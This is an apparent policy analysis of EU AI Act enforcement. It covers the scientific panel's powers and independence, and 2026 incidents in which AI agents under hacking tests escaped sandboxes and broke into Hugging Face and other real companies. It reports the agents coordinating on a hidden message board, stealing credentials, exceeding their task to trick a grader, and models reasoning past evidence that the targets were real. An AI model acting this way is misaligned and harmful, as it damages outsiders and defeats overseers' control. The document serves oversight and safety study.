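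The Commission published this list a year before the break-ins of summer 2026. The list is decent evidence for Virkkunen's argument that the EU had expected the technology to change, since her officials were already looking for people who understood how a model might escape its test environment. But recruitment was slow. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, and the Commission did not announce the members until 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The AI Office therefore held its first ten months of dialogues with companies without the panel, and the members had two months to settle in before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

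The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Under the regulation, the panel recommends candidates for both posts by a majority of its members, and the Commission appoints them. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a professor at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Moës has led The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit.

Candidates who met the criteria but were not appointed went onto a reserve list. The Commission can use it to replace a member it dismisses, for example for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality.

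### Who sits on the panel

According to the European Commission's page on the panel, most members work in universities, and the rest belong to independent research groups, civil-society organisations or bodies linked to the public sector. Ten belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. The best-known member is probably Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. The panel also includes legal scholars Michèle Finck and Céline Castets-Renard, economist Jakub Growiec, and biosecurity specialists Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu.

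The regulation requires the panel to have between one and three nationals of each EU country, and of each European Free Trade Association (EFTA) country in the European Economic Area (EEA), if suitable candidates apply. Nationals of all these countries together must make up at least four-fifths of the panel, or 48 of its 60 members.

The published list meets both quotas:

| Nationality | Members |
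|---|---|
| EU (all 27 countries) | 47 |
| Iceland and Norway (EFTA and EEA) | 2 |
| **Total that counts towards the four-fifths** | **49** |
| Switzerland (EFTA but not EEA) | 1 |
| Canada, United Kingdom, United States (two each) | 6 |
| Australia, China, Egypt, Ukraine (one each) | 4 |
| **All members** | **60** |

The share is therefore just under 82%. Under the binding text, the count is 49, one more than the minimum. The June 2025 press release referred more loosely to people from "the EU or EFTA Member States", which would also include the Swiss member and bring the count to 50. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have the maximum of three members. Liechtenstein, the remaining country in both EFTA and the EEA, has none, which the regulation permits if no suitable candidate applied.

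The quotas limit how far the Commission can choose members on expertise alone. The rule of one member per country can take up 30 of the 60 places, although the Commission may relax it to cover all the necessary fields. The Commission filled 11 of the 12 places open to other nationalities, which suggests it wanted as much outside expertise as the rules allowed.

Members' nationalities do not always match where they work. Mantas Mazeika counts as Lithuanian but is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which announced his appointment (CAIS, 2026). Ó hÉigeartaigh counts as Irish and works in Britain. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany announced the selection of Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin, who count as Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese. The four-fifths rule ensures that most members are European citizens, but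 not that they work in Europe.

### Raising a qualified alert

A qualified alert is the strongest step the panel can take. The procedure, under Article 90 of the Act and the implementing regulation, is as follows:

1. *Grounds.* The panel must have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. Members can start preparing an alert at any time, without the Commission's permission.
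2. *Vote.* At least a simple majority of the members must support the alert.
3. *Submission.* The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure interface, with the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and its reasons.
4. *Decision.* The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use the Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93. The two weeks start only once the alert is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more information before then.
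5. *Follow-up.* If the AI Office decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, and the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures. Otherwise it closes the alert.

An alert can lead to a request for information, an evaluation of the model or measures against the provider. It can also lead to the model being designated as having systemic risk, which is useful mainly for models that the compute threshold misses. For a model already classified as having systemic risk, the panel would base an alert on a concrete risk.

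The regulation requires a majority "of the members of the scientific panel", not of the votes cast. With 60 members, an alert needs 31 votes in favour. If only 40 members voted and 30 of them were in favour, the alert would fail. Abstaining or missing the vote therefore has the same effect as voting against. The regulation justifies the threshold by the possible consequences of an alert for a provider. This is reasonable, but the threshold makes it difficult to issue an alert quickly because the panel's members all have other jobs.

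The panel's rules of procedure must cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects before a deadline. If the panel used this method for alerts, members who did not reply would in effect count in favour, which could make a majority easier to reach. A provider might then dispute whether a majority had taken the decision, so an explicit vote would be safer for any decision that could lead to a fine.

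The AI Office can act without an alert, so the panel's power to issue one matters most when the office has overlooked a model or is reluctant to confront a company. Yet the regulation gives the panel little leverage over a reluctant office. The office must evaluate an alert and decide what to do, but the regulation does not require it to explain why it closed one or to tell the AI Board that it did. The procedure for information requests is stricter on both points.

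### Asking for information from a company

Under Article 91(3), the panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider, but it cannot demand them itself. The rapporteur for one of the panel's tasks must make the request, and at least 20 of the 60 members must authorise it. As with alerts, the threshold is a third of all members, not just of those who vote. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary.

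The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete request to assess whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It can refuse, but it must give the panel its reasons. It must also report regularly to the AI Board on the requests and its decisions. Even if the office finds a request justified, the regulation says only that it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission.

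Only the rapporteur and the contributors can see the company's answers, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use the material only for the stated purpose and explain how it will stay confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

This causes a problem when the panel wants to use the information for an alert. A company's internal test results are likely to be the best evidence that a model is dangerous, but only the rapporteur and two contributors would have seen the company's documents. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 would have to come from members who had not seen them. Those members could rely on the rapporteur's judgement, as committees often do, but the confidentiality rules may limit how much the rapporteur can tell them.

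The Commission also controls who becomes a rapporteur. Members can begin work on an alert without its permission, but they cannot formally request information unless one of them is a rapporteur. An investigation the Commission did not want could therefore rely only on public evidence and what members already knew.

Public evidence may sometimes be enough, since companies and outside researchers often publish accounts of incidents. The panel can also hold hearings with outside parties. If at least three members ask for a hearing, the chair can request it from the secretariat, which must publish a list of the participants and the conclusions. Companies do not have to answer questions at a hearing, though refusing to attend could embarrass them.

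The panel cannot use these powers to make decisions that bind anyone outside it. It cannot oblige the Commission to open an investigation, fine a company or stop the release of a model. Its influence depends on the quality of its advice and on whether the AI Office acts on it.

### Ties to AI companies and to the Commission

Under Article 68 of the Act, members must be impartial and may not seek or take instructions from anyone. Each must publicly declare their interests, and the AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts of interest. The regulation also bars members from being employed by, or having a contract with, a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during their term.

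The European Commission's call for applicants applied the same ban, without qualification, from the time of application. The regulation limits the ban to relationships "which could affect" the expert's independence. Some such limit is necessary, because otherwise a paid ChatGPT subscription would disqualify a member. But this wording leaves the AI Office to judge which relationships matter.

Applicants had to list on the declaration form their employment, consultancy, unpaid posts, legal work and seats on scientific advisory bodies from the previous five years, if the organisation had an interest in the panel's field. They also had to declare research support received by them or their institution, and current investments above a certain value. The form covers governments and non-profit organisations as well as companies, and members must declare relevant circumstances of their partners, children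 and parents. A declared interest does not by itself disqualify anyone. A member could own shares in a provider without breaking the ban on employment and contracts, but the AI Office would have to decide whether the shares created a conflict.

Some members have worked closely with companies that the panel may have to judge. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton are former OpenAI employees. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. Both organisations are non-governmental evaluators that test models by agreement with developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. These agreements are between the developer and the evaluator, so they do not obviously put the evaluator's employees in the "contractual relationship" that the regulation prohibits. But evaluators depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and a developer could withdraw that access from an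 evaluator whose staff had helped to bring a case against the developer.

Excluding all these people would be a mistake. Very few experts have tested the most advanced models before release, and nearly all of them needed a developer's cooperation to do it. A panel without them would have fewer conflicts of interest but would know less about how the tests work and where they fail. A sensible alternative is to keep members off tasks that involve a company their employer depends on. The regulation allows this because the Commission must consider possible conflicts of interest when it assigns tasks. The AI Office has meanwhile held a workshop on the qualifications and independence outside testers should have, which is the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

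The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) doubted that such management could work. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and capturing academia to influence regulators indirectly. It also predicts that companies will successfully challenge decisions in court if the panel is not objectively impartial, citing a pharmaceuticals case as precedent.

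The legal warning is the more useful part of this argument. A qualified alert is not binding, but a company that had to withdraw a model after one could try to challenge the Commission's decision by citing a panel member's conflict of interest. The Commission therefore has a strong reason to be careful about who drafts an alert. Some conflicts are easy to manage, so the claim that managing them is impossible goes too far. If a member's employer tests models for one company, someone else can work on that company. Conflicts from research funding are harder to manage because one large donor may support many universities, and the effect on any single academic is difficult to see.

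Companies could also object to experts' ties to campaigning organisations. The Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika works, campaigns publicly about the dangers of advanced AI. Uuk reported that in November The Future Society, which Moës has led, joined an open letter asking EU leaders to enforce the rules in full, including through fines and removal from the market. A campaigning organisation does not profit from a weak evaluation, so these ties are less worrying than money from a provider. But a company facing an alert would probably raise them, and the duty of impartiality also applies to critics of the industry.

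The independence rules cover ties to the Commission in much less detail. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist and member of the panel, is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. The ban on employment and contracts applies to providers, so it does not prevent this. His dual role is useful because he can explain what the office needs and help it use the panel's advice. It is more awkward if the panel wants to press the office to act, because he would be advising the office that has to respond. With one vote in 60 he can hardly decide the outcome, but the panel would be more clearly independent if he did not vote on alerts.

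The AI Office also helps to run the secretariat that identifies conflicts, and it can dismiss a member who breaks the independence rules. Outsiders can partly check its decisions because the secretariat must publish members' names, CVs and declarations of interests. The Commission has put the biographies and declarations online in a single document alongside the list of members. Members must update their declarations whenever their circumstances change, which matters because people in the field often move between companies, evaluators and universities.

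### The panel's first six months

The panel held its first regular meeting online in the summer of 2026. Even an immediate alert about the July break-in at Hugging Face could not have led to formal measures before August.

Virkkunen attended the special meeting on 9 October. According to the Commission's page on the panel, the meeting covered incidents in which companies had lost control of models, as well as technical developments in monitorability and recursive self-improvement. Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes down before it acts. Both developments affect how long the Act's methods will keep working. Evaluators learn less from a test if they cannot follow the model's reasoning, and a company that uses AI to speed up its research may produce new models faster than regulators can examine them.

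After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Virkkunen's statement that the experts would inform the Commission's work therefore came true within weeks. The Commission did not say which members drafted the questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone from an evaluator that works with the two companies took part.

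In mid-November Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës met the Advisory Forum to discuss how the bodies could work together. Two days later Ó hÉigeartaigh presented the panel to the AI Board (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026). Both meetings were introductory, and the panel was still planning its main work.

It met in person for the first time on 23 November, in Brussels, with some members online. In the morning the AI Office described its first enforcement actions and the subjects on which it wanted scientific advice, and invited members to propose topics of their own. In the afternoon the members discussed the scope of their initial work in five fields:

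- evaluations;
- cyber risk;
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control.

Most of these match the systemic risks the Commission had in mind when enforcement began. Fundamental rights have no field of their own, though they may come under socio-technical risks. It is sensible for 60 people with different specialities to start by deciding the scope, but by then the members had served nearly a quarter of their two-year term.

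No qualified alert is publicly known. The Commission mentioned none in its accounts of the October and November meetings, but this is fairly weak evidence that none was issued, because the regulation's list of documents to be published does not specifically include alerts. The list does include the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for trade secrets, confidential business information and the EU's strategic interests. An alert about the summer's incidents might have added little once the AI Office had begun questioning the companies.

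The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly and co-chaired by Bengio, published its assessment of the Hugging Face break-in before the EU panel held its special meeting. It released the brief on 21 September and announced it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The UN panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control AI agents, and that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities. Unlike the EU panel, it has no regulator that must respond to its warnings within two weeks.

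The UN experts also found that the problem for governments was shifting from models to agents. The EU panel can advise on both, since its tasks cover general-purpose AI systems as well as models, but under Article 90 it can raise alerts only about models. If one company built a dangerous agent on another's model, the panel would have to issue its alert about the model, even if the agent's builder was more to blame.

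## OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and the exemption for testing

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without any human telling them to. The incident is a hard case for Virkkunen's claim that the AI Act covers a model's whole life cycle, because it happened during an internal test and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage.

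### The models and the test

That model was an internal research prototype comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few of its staff used it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, also took part. OpenAI tested it with fewer safeguards than customers get. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, put its share of the activity at roughly 5%.

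Both models were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent vulnerable software, which it has to exploit to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI uses the benchmark to find out how much harm a model could do, so it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, though they could install software through a service inside OpenAI's network.

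Some of the tasks were impossible, which the benchmark's developers had not intended. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. OpenAI concluded that its agents rarely gave up, and that they tried riskier methods the longer they were stuck.

### What the agents did

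OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave notes for one another in the software service and to reach the internet through it. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the benchmark. They got in by using login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and by exploiting previously unknown weaknesses in the platform's own systems.

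The evaluator METR and Redwood Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but they were organised. One agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods.

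Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some left the board for that reason, a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, and others carried on. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because Hugging Face was not its target, then resumed when another agent posted the word "GO".

The agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report. They gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for its cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, in a timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Although the agents could have taken far more than they did,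 Hugging Face found that the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark.

Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flags by the intended route. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' results.

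The investigators' explanation is more convincing because they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the motive mostly from the agents' actions. However, OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could redact non-public information, and the volume of material forced the investigators to rely on AI tools that they considered often unreliable. In both explanations, the agents were trying to cheat. This matters for the AI Act's duty to assess risks because developers have known for years that models cheat on tests, so OpenAI could have foreseen the motive, if not the scale.

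One of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk, sits on the EU's Scientific Panel, which therefore has a member who knows the incident at first hand.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack, but Hugging Face was the first to discover the break-in and make it public:

- *Late May.* An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
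- *27 June.* A security alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- *4 to 7 July.* The agents' activity brought down the software service. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found, wiped the board in the process, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents had set up a new board by the next day.
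- *16 July.* Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, which its own AI-assisted monitoring had detected earlier that week.
- *17 July.* OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
- *19 and 20 July.* An alert about suspicious activity on OpenAI's own network started an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face a day later.
- *21 July.* OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its models were responsible.
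- *26 August.* OpenAI and the outside investigators published their full reports.

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, it did not know whose model had attacked it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company considered both a commercial model with its protections removed and a freely downloadable one. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI asked about its own data without knowing that its agents were the intruders.

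This was a loss of control in a fairly strict sense. The agents acted outside the limits OpenAI had set, and for a week OpenAI could not stop them because it did not know what they were doing. Once it found out, it quickly shut the tests down. OpenAI has since found that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

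### The words of the exemption

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Companies must still follow other EU law during this work. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions".

The definitions of these terms are in the European Commission's *Article 3* page:

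- *Placing on the market* means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time. The company must supply it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, but it need not charge for it.
- *Putting into service* applies only to AI systems, meaning the products built around models. It covers supplying a system to its first user, as well as a company's own use of it in the EU, provided that the system serves its intended purpose.
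- *Testing in real-world conditions* means temporarily trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that it complies with the Act.

On a literal reading, the limit on real-world testing does not apply to an accidental escape, even one that reaches a real target such as Hugging Face. The definition of real-world testing describes a trial that a company chooses to hold outside the laboratory. OpenAI chose a simulated environment, and attacking Hugging Face was not the purpose of the test. The definition also mentions only AI systems, not models.

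Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute takes a broader view. In comments reported by MLex (2026), he said that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. Presumably he means that attacking a stranger's servers is no longer a "testing activity", whatever the company intended. This is hard to dispute as policy but weaker as a reading of the law, because any failure by OpenAI lay in how it ran the test, and the article exempts running a test.

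The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. The duties in Articles 53 to 55 apply only to general-purpose models, so a prototype might be exempt from them even without Article 2(8).

### The Commission's life-cycle reading

The Commission says its rules apply long before a model is launched. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that companies must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns its general abilities from a huge amount of data.

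The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025, a year before the incident. Under these guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes everything the provider later does to the model, before or after launch. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate that risk continuously throughout the life cycle. When Virkkunen told Reuters in October that the Act covers "the whole life cycle", she was repeating established policy.

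The Act's text gives this reading some support. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from development, and Article 52 requires them to notify the Commission before training is finished. These duties would make little sense if the Act never applied to anything that happens before launch.

However, these provisions are consistent with Article 2(8) if the Act imposes duties during development only on companies that later place the model on the market, since only they count as its providers. On that reading, a company that intends to launch a model in December has to manage its risks in July, while a company that never launches the model has no such duty.

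Pistillo (2025), who works at the evaluator Apollo Research, draws a similar distinction in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. One question is what a company must do before releasing a model that the Act covers, and the other is whether the Act covers models that a company only uses itself. The Commission's statement about the life cycle answers the first question but not the second, which is the one that applies to the prototype that drove the attack on Hugging Face.

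The guidelines might still cover such a model, because their examples of placing on the market include using a model in "internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or in internal processes that affect people's rights in the EU. The Commission accordingly told MLex that internal use, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, "might" amount to placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually.

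Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty. He is right. Before a company starts a test, it needs to know whether the law applies, and a case-by-case assessment after an incident comes too late.

### The case for a market-based reading

Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation", built around the moment when a product enters the market or comes into use. He said that there was no clear consensus on whether the Act covers unreleased models, and that using the AI Office's powers on them raised complex questions of interpretation.

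*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the think tank cep, concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because the test was internal and the affected model had not been released. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex that after recent advances, particularly in cybersecurity, the Act was clearly not enough to regulate the most advanced models.

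Scannell also said that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its powers stop at fines. This seems to conflict with Article 93, which provides for restriction, withdrawal and recall. His other point, that restricting a model may achieve little if people can still get it on the internet, is more convincing.

There are good reasons for the market-based reading. Legislators usually leave research alone because most experiments harm nobody, and because having to satisfy a regulator at every stage would slow down small laboratories as well as large ones. But that reasoning holds only if experiments stay in the laboratory. Lagodinsky argued that the risk from these models arises once the technology exists, not when a company offers it to the public. He thinks the Act should be enough for the most advanced models, but that lawmakers would have to update it if the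 exemption turned out to cover agents that escape.

Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes that the Commission already has the powers it needs. He told Soares that the AI Office can obtain access to models, run independent evaluations, require mitigation and ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models. He thinks it lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. But he spoke of restricting and recalling models "placed on the EU market". His argument is strong for those models, but it doesn't settle whether the powers cover the unreleased prototype.

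### GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol is the easier case because OpenAI describes it as commercially available, and the exemption covers testing "prior to" a model's being placed on the market. If the model was available in the EU by July, the exemption no longer applied to tests of it, even on the market-based reading.

The Act's duties apply to the underlying model, which remains the same when a company removes the safeguards. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as the same model throughout its development, sale and use. OpenAI would therefore have a weak argument if it said it was testing something different because the version in the test had no production filters and ran without the product's instructions and tools.

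The AI Office could therefore use its full range of powers over GPT-5.6 Sol. It could demand documents about how OpenAI contained the model during tests. If an evaluation raised serious concern, it could also ask the company to monitor every internal hacking test. A fine for failings in July alone would be open to objection, because these powers began only on 2 August. A fine for failings that continued after that date would be easier to defend.

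GPT-5.6 Sol played a small part in the attack, which limits what such a case could achieve, but that part was not trivial. One agent running on the model executed code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. More usefully for investigators, these agents shared a message board with those running on the research model. OpenAI would find it difficult to explain how it had failed to contain one model without explaining much about the other.

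### The unreleased research model

On the market-based reading, the AI Office has no powers under the Act over the research model. It could ask OpenAI about the model, but OpenAI would not have to answer. OpenAI first called it a "pre-release model" (OpenAI, 2026), which suggested a coming launch. A week later, the company added that the model was an internal research prototype, "never intended for public release". The correction matters legally because a company preparing to sell a model in Europe has to get ready for the Act, while one that keeps an equally dangerous model to itself may not have to.

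The Commission could try to bring the model under the Act through its example of internal use, but this would be difficult. A prototype used by a few researchers is not obviously essential to any product, even if their findings later improve one. The agents might have affected people's rights in the EU by reading personal data, but Hugging Face reported that the only customer records the agents had read were operational data related to search queries.

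Relying on the break-in to bring the model under the Act is also somewhat circular. If the Act applied only because the model had affected outsiders, the duty to prevent such harm would begin only after the harm had occurred.

Pistillo's analysis predates the incident and generally favours applying the Act to internal models, but it is of little help here. On Pistillo's proposed reading, the Act covers a model that a company puts to use internally, unless the company developed and uses it solely for scientific research. Research and testing before that internal use would arguably remain exempt. OpenAI could say that the prototype was still in testing, or that it served only research.

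The guidelines' broad definition of a model may be a better route. It counts everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. If OpenAI built the prototype from the same run as a model it sells, the Commission could treat the prototype as a stage in the life of a model already on the market. OpenAI has said that the prototype is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that does not show whether the two came from the same run. The AI Office could ask OpenAI whether they did.

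In another part of the incident, on 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model gained administrator access to a cluster in OpenAI's own research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, that model belonged to the same family as the company's next model, Astra, but its later training was different. If the two shared a pre-training run, the guidelines would treat them as a single model, and placing Astra on the EU market would make the unreleased model part of the same life cycle.

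A court could reject this argument by deciding that the Act's exclusion of research prototypes prevails over the Commission's non-binding definition. Still, the argument depends on how OpenAI trained its models rather than on the damage they did, so the Commission could rely on it before an incident.

If either route succeeded, the AI Office would have the same powers over the prototype as over GPT-5.6 Sol, and could test how readily the prototype attacks outside systems.

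### Whether withdrawal would have helped

Withdrawing a model from the market would not have prevented the break-in. The prototype was not on sale, and OpenAI could have kept testing GPT-5.6 Sol after withdrawing it in Europe.

Withdrawal would even have removed the safer version, which was the one European customers had access to. The danger came from models running at OpenAI without that version's protections. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model worked with ChatGPT's usual instructions and tools.

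Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools, but told Soares that a company can respond by fixing the fault or by shutting down the model and using another. OpenAI had already shut down the prototype. It said it had ended all work with the prototype's model family by 23 July, except for one version that it found and stopped on 29 July. By the time the Commission's powers began, banning the prototype would have had no practical effect.

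The measures most likely to have prevented the break-in were OpenAI's own. Its staff could have stopped the test after the alert of 27 June, monitored the agents' reasoning or isolated the sandboxes more completely. Pandit suggested regulators could require restrictions on internet access until a company has solved its safety problems. He also proposed checking whether companies keep their promises under the Code of Practice. OpenAI signed the Code, which commits companies to managing risk during development, before a model reaches the market. A breach of the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act, but it would weaken OpenAI's claim to have met its legal duties.

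The threat of withdrawal could still have had an indirect effect. A company that wants to keep selling in Europe has a reason to cooperate over models it does not sell there, and this is the most plausible basis for Benifei's confidence in the existing powers. But the AI Office can only use that leverage if it learns about a dangerous test in time, and in July OpenAI's own leadership did not understand what was happening. Küsters points to aviation, where independent accident investigators examine test flights as well as certified operations. An equivalent body for AI would investigate accidents whether or not the model was for sale, but it would not approve tests in advance.

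### Other EU laws

Article 2(8) exempts research from the AI Act but not from other EU law. If agents collect personal data about people in the EU, data protection law may apply whether or not the model is on the market. This seems a minor issue in the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents read few customer records.

Gori pointed to the EU's Product Liability Directive, which lets people claim compensation for damage caused by defective products, including software. A manufacturer can defend itself by arguing that the product left its control against its will. Gori's question is whether an AI company need only say that it did not want the incident, or whether one should examine what it did to prevent it. Examining prevention would be the more sensible test for agents, because otherwise a company with weak containment could use the escape as its defence. The directive would not help Hugging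 Face, however, since it compensates individuals rather than companies. It also applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Criminal law is the most obvious remedy for a break-in. All EU countries must punish people who intentionally access computer systems without permission. The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why the United States was not charging OpenAI under its computer fraud law, and compared the case with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. In Europe, prosecutors would have difficulty proving intent, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Carelessness would be easier to show, for example in the decision of 27 June to let the test continue, but the EU's rules on hacking do not require countries to criminalise it.

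## The Anthropic, Google and Meta break-ins and the duty to test models

Two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its records for similar cases. By 18 September Anthropic, Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests. All of those tests ran in environments built by Irregular, a company that AI developers hire to measure how well their models can hack.

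Virkkunen answered the charge that the AI Act is outdated by saying that it requires risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring. In these incidents, the risk assessment itself caused the damage, in an outside firm's test environment.

### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic's models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could search. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had switched off its usual misuse filters for the tests.

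The company began its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, and it disclosed them on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. A fourth case followed on 9 September.

- *Claude Opus 4.7* took a real company for the fictional target, which had the same name. Over four runs it collected login credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's July statement did not mention that the model had also deleted records, which appeared in the September account.
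- *Claude Mythos 5* uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most programmers install Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to enter the company's database.
- *An internal research model* scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.
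- *An early version of Claude Opus 4.6* broke into third parties' systems in January 2026, after failing to abort its task.

The July review missed the January case because its automated search left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, an evaluator it had asked to investigate independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to read the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious. The search was thorough, but the result depends largely on Claude's reading of transcripts from other Claude models.

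Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning the fault lay more in the test set-up than in the models. By that account, the models attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise. The company was also cautiously encouraged that its newest model had stopped on its own.

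In September Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. Its researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 test from several points and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model kept attacking in most of its reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

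Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models as well as to the open connection. The faults are biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. This explanation is more convincing than the first because it comes from experiments and is less flattering to the company. The open connection still mattered a great deal, since none of the models could have reached a stranger's server from a sealed network.

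Newer models behave better but still need containment. In a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these results predict behaviour outside a simulation.

### The same fault at Meta and Google

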